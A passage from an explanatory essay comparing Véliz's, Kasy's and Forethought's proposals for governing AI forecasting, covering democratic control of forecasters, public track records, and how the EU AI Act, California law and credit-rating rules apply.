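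A more serious problem is her claim that better predictions of human behaviour are a sign that someone is controlling it. Her extreme example is a prisoner, whose location tomorrow is easy to predict. But AI forecasters nearly caught up with Metaculus's professionals mostly by getting better at finding and weighing evidence, without gaining control over the events they predicted.

Véliz also says that a country is a democracy only when nobody knows who will win the next election. But an election can be free even when its winner is predictable. If 70% of voters firmly support one candidate, a forecaster might give her a 99% chance of winning, and the election is still free if she would lose should enough voters change their minds. Véliz's argument does support suspicion of accurate forecasts from anyone who can also control the outcome. For example, a ruling party that perfectly predicts its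 own share of the vote may have rigged the result.

Her argument is more convincing about rules that turn a probability into a decision. In Britain, she says, legal insurance pays for a case only if the insurer thinks the client has at least a 51% chance of winning. Suppose 100 tenants each have a 45% chance of winning against the same landlord. None of them gets funding, although on average 45 would win. The landlord can block funding for every case by keeping each tenant's chance just below 51%. Whoever makes the forecast has similar power near the threshold, because lowering an honest 52% to 50% would deny the tenant a lawyer.

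### Does preparation avoid the need for forecasts?

According to SuperSummary's *Prophecy*, Véliz's example of preparation is an aeroplane, which engineers build to survive many kinds of trouble without predicting each one. But engineers still need to estimate how strong gusts can get and how often parts fail, or they wouldn't know how strong to make the wings. A government also has to choose between flood barriers and vaccines, because it can't afford to prepare fully for everything. When asked why not both predict and prepare, Véliz told McBrien and colleagues that she encourages people to do both, which makes her position more reasonable but less distinctive.

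Preparation can still make a false forecast less harmful. Suppose a flood, an epidemic and a cyberattack each have an independent 5% chance of happening next year. For $10 million, a city could buy generators, hospital beds and training that would prevent $100 million of harm if at least one of these disasters happened. The purchase is worthwhile if the chance of at least one disaster is above 10%, and that chance is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14.3%.

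Now suppose a forecaster wrongly puts the flood risk at 2.5%. The chance of at least one emergency appears to be about 12%, so the general preparations still look worthwhile. But a flood barrier that also costs $10 million and would prevent $250 million of flood damage is worth building only if the chance of a flood is above 4%. The false forecast would lead the city to reject a barrier that the honest forecast justifies. The city still needs forecasts, but general preparations keep it from relying on a single one for everything.

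The same applies to nuclear war. If a government is confident that enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack, it has less reason to fire first when a system like RYAN warns of one.

Cohen also thinks Véliz retreats from politics. Véliz says that prophets lose their influence over people who don't want worldly power, and The Philosopher asks whether this includes charities trying to save indigenous peoples from extermination. Those charities need power and have good reason to care about the future. Véliz's advice to treat predictions as "invitations for defiance" partly answers this objection. Muhammad Ali predicted that his 1971 fight with Joe Frazier would be no contest, but Frazier won. Campaigners could likewise treat a forecast of defeat as a measure of how much work they have to do.

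It is less clear what a government should do. Véliz wants courts to decide bail and sentences on evidence that the accused can contest, instead of on a prediction of what they will do. This is a definite proposal for decisions about individuals, but it has no obvious equivalent for a defence minister, who has to predict whether a neighbouring country is about to invade.

### Kasy: democratic control of the means of prediction

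Maximilian Kasy's 2025 book *The Means of Prediction* is about who chooses the objectives of AI systems. An AI system makes decisions that maximise some measurable objective, such as clicks on advertisements. Kasy argues that, in practice, whoever controls data, computing power, expertise and energy chooses that objective. His title plays on Karl Marx's "means of production". He wants the people affected by AI systems to have a democratic say in what those systems maximise.

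Giving each person rights over her own data wouldn't be enough, in his view, because information about some people reveals a lot about others. If most of a town's residents share their spending records, a company can make a good guess about a neighbour who refused. People therefore have to make some decisions about data together.

Even if everyone agrees that forecasts should be accurate, such a vote is still needed, because accuracy doesn't settle which questions deserve an answer or who should see the answers first. It also doesn't settle whether to publish the calm or the alarming forecast for the invented bank, since either would prove correct. Somebody has to decide that saving the bank matters, and Kasy wants the public to make that kind of choice.

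Democratic control of a forecaster would need different arrangements for each of the four resources. For data, a public body could buy licences to specialist datasets, or the law could require owners to sell them to all forecasters on equal terms. Public data centres could supply the computing power. A government would have to pay experts enough to stop AI companies from hiring them all. Governments already have some control over energy through planning permission and grid connections, but this is a crude tool, because refusing a connection can stop a data centre from running but can't make its forecasts honest.

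The cost depends on how much the public needs to own. Almost any government could afford a scaffold as good as the one that won the Metaculus Cup, but the government would still depend on the company that supplied the language model. It could reduce this dependence by running a model with published weights on its own computers, though that model might be less capable. Training a leading model of its own would cost far more.

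### Who would control a public forecaster?

Public ownership doesn't guarantee public control. The Soviet state owned RYAN, and Soviet citizens had no say over it. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to abuse their power. She noted that people disagree strongly about whether a dictatorship run by the American government or one run by Google would be worse.

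A ministry would be the worst choice to run a public forecaster, since it would be predicting the results of its own policies. An independent agency would be better. One example is Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which has produced the official economic forecasts since 2010. Ministers don't write its forecasts, and it publishes reviews of its past errors. But the law bars it from examining what alternative policies would do, so an opposition party can't ask it to forecast the effects of a rival budget. Ministers therefore still control which policies it examines.

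A citizens' assembly chosen by lot could help to set the questions. For example, it could require the agency to forecast the effects of every major party's programme, and to publish warnings about banks only in a form unlikely to start a run. The assembly shouldn't vote on the probabilities, because a majority can be wrong about whether a ceasefire will last.

National democratic control also excludes some people whom forecasts affect. If a French public forecaster says an Italian bank is likely to fail, Italian depositors may lose their savings, but they have no vote in France. Kasy's principle that affected people should have a say would require international control, which few international bodies could exercise.

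### Forethought: good forecasts for everyone

Forethought imagines a world in which anyone can get forecasts as good as a superforecaster's at any time, along with help thinking through scenarios. Other tools would gather public information about current events, trace a claim to its origin, or show how often a politician or company has been right in the past. AI makes this possible because it can do the research cheaply and bring together knowledge that now stays within groups of specialists.

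Much of this already exists in an early form. A union negotiating over wages could buy several forecasts of next year's inflation for a few dollars and compare them with the employer's. How much better forecasts help depends on the situation. A town preparing for a flood benefits from any improvement in its own forecast, but the union also needs to know nearly as much as the employer, whose forecaster may be better than any the union can buy. Forethought distinguishes between improving everyone's understanding (raising the floor) and improving that of the people who already understand the most (raising the ceiling). It leaves open which would do more good, but raising only the ceiling would widen the gap that worries Hadshar.

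A public forecast can reach people who wouldn't consult a private forecasting tool even if they had access to one. The head of an AI company, for example, may not want to ask whether his plan is likely to end in disaster, but a published forecast can reach him through his staff, journalists or critics. Outsiders can also examine the reasons behind it. Because chatbots search public material, a good public forecast can also inform people who have never heard of the organisation that made it.

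Public track records would make the forecasts easier to judge, if the records are complete. Suppose a company gives each of 100 events a 75% chance and only 60 happen, so it was overconfident. If it deletes 20 of its 40 failures, the record shows 60 successes in 80 forecasts, which is 75%. To prevent this, an independent body could store every forecast with its exact wording and date before the outcome is known. A company would then have to explain any gaps in its record. Users would still need to compare the company's forecasts with those of its rivals to catch a slant in a few important forecasts.

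### Could wide access deepen dependence?

Forethought lists several ways its proposal could go wrong. People who leave their thinking to AI may lose the ability to think critically. They may also trust an early, flawed system so much that a better one can't replace it. Some systems might not be tracking the truth, and no one would be able to tell. Access to the best systems will probably remain unequal.

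These dangers could reinforce themselves. An AI system's forecast may appear in articles that developers use to train the next system, which then repeats the forecast as if many sources supported it. People with poor tools are also worse at recognising better ones. Forethought thinks good tools could likewise help people choose and build even better ones. It expects that AI could make public understanding much better or much worse than it has ever been.

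This account of what could happen is plausible, but Forethought reports no experiment that shows which direction is more likely, and its historical examples range from the Enlightenment to Scientology. It also acknowledges limits on how bad things could get, since people aren't endlessly suggestible and can sometimes check beliefs against the world. Forecasts can be checked against events, so users will soon notice if a system keeps getting next month's elections wrong, whatever else they have forgotten. This check is much weaker for a forecast about 2040.

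Free access could also lead most people to use the same forecaster, because it is good and costs nothing. If it then predicted that a bank would fail, the forecast could reach enough depositors to cause a run. Giving everyone access to several independent forecasters would be safer than giving everyone the best one, even if the average forecast became slightly less accurate.

### What the law already requires

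The European Union's AI Act puts many of its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Once those duties apply, developers will have to keep records, state how accurate a system is and design it so that people can oversee it. The list of high-risk uses includes hiring, marking exams, credit scoring, some policing and decisions about asylum. Most of these are decisions about individuals. Estimating the chance of a war, a recession or a government's collapse doesn't by itself put a system on the list.

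The Act covers some systems that assess the risk posed by a particular person who wants to enter the EU. The European Parliament also proposed covering systems that forecast migration trends, but the final law left them out. An estimate of how many people will arrive next summer can affect thousands of them, even though it isn't a prediction about any one of them.

Elections are a partial exception. A system counts as high-risk if its developer intends it to influence the result of an election or how people vote. A forecast meant to discourage one party's supporters might therefore qualify, but an honest forecast that happened to discourage them would not. The Act also excludes systems that serve only military, defence or national-security purposes, so it would not cover a modern RYAN.

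Other parts of the Act place few requirements on public forecasts. Someone who publishes AI-written text to inform people about matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. The disclosure doesn't have to include the forecaster's record or who paid for the forecast. The Act also bans deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm. In principle this ban could cover a deliberately slanted forecast, but a regulator would have to prove the deception.

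California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Like the EU's Act, it doesn't require a company to publish its record of predicting public events or to let an auditor check that record.

Financial law goes further in regulating credit-rating agencies, which also make forecasts, since a rating is an opinion about whether a borrower will repay. A downgrade can also help cause the default it predicts, because it raises the borrower's costs. In the EU, the agencies must register with a regulator, disclose their methods and supply data on how their past ratings turned out. A similar law for AI forecasters could apply only to those with a large audience, which would exempt hobbyists. But the EU rules don't apply to private ratings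 that a single client orders for its own use. A law that copied this exemption would not cover the forecasts that hedge funds and ministers buy in confidence.

### What each proposal would change

| Proposal | Ownership | Deference | Slanted forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Véliz: rely less on predictions about people | Leaves it as it is | Reduces it directly, if people follow the advice | Limits the harm, because fewer decisions depend on a forecast |
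| Kasy: democratic control | Gives the public a say over data, computing, expertise and energy | Might increase it, because a forecast becomes official | Weakens the commercial motive but may add a political one |
| Forethought: good forecasts for everyone | Widens access but can leave the models with their owners | Might increase it, because forecasts become cheap and convenient | Exposes some of them through rival forecasts and public records |

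Véliz wants less prediction and Forethought wants more, but their proposals are partly compatible. Véliz objects mainly to institutions that use predictions to decide what happens to particular people, while Forethought wants citizens to have forecasts that help them judge institutions. A country could stop judges from using predictions in bail hearings and still publish the chance that a new prison policy will reduce crime. They still disagree about forecasts that influence large groups, such as a prediction that a bank will fail or a party will lose.

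Only Kasy's proposal deals directly with ownership, but it is the slowest and most expensive. Public track records would be much cheaper, and a government could require them without owning anything. They would also help keep a public forecaster honest if the country later built one.

None of the three proposals does much about a forecast that a supplier gives to one minister in secret. Véliz's advice depends on the minister taking it, public ownership wouldn't stop officials from keeping forecasts confidential, and rivals can't challenge a forecast they haven't seen. Hadshar's suggestion of stricter rules for governments that buy AI systems could help more. A purchase contract could require the supplier to store every forecast and its sources, so that a parliamentary committee could examine them in private and publish the accuracy scores later. The committee might miss a slant, but the minister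 would no longer be the only person outside the company able to see the forecast.
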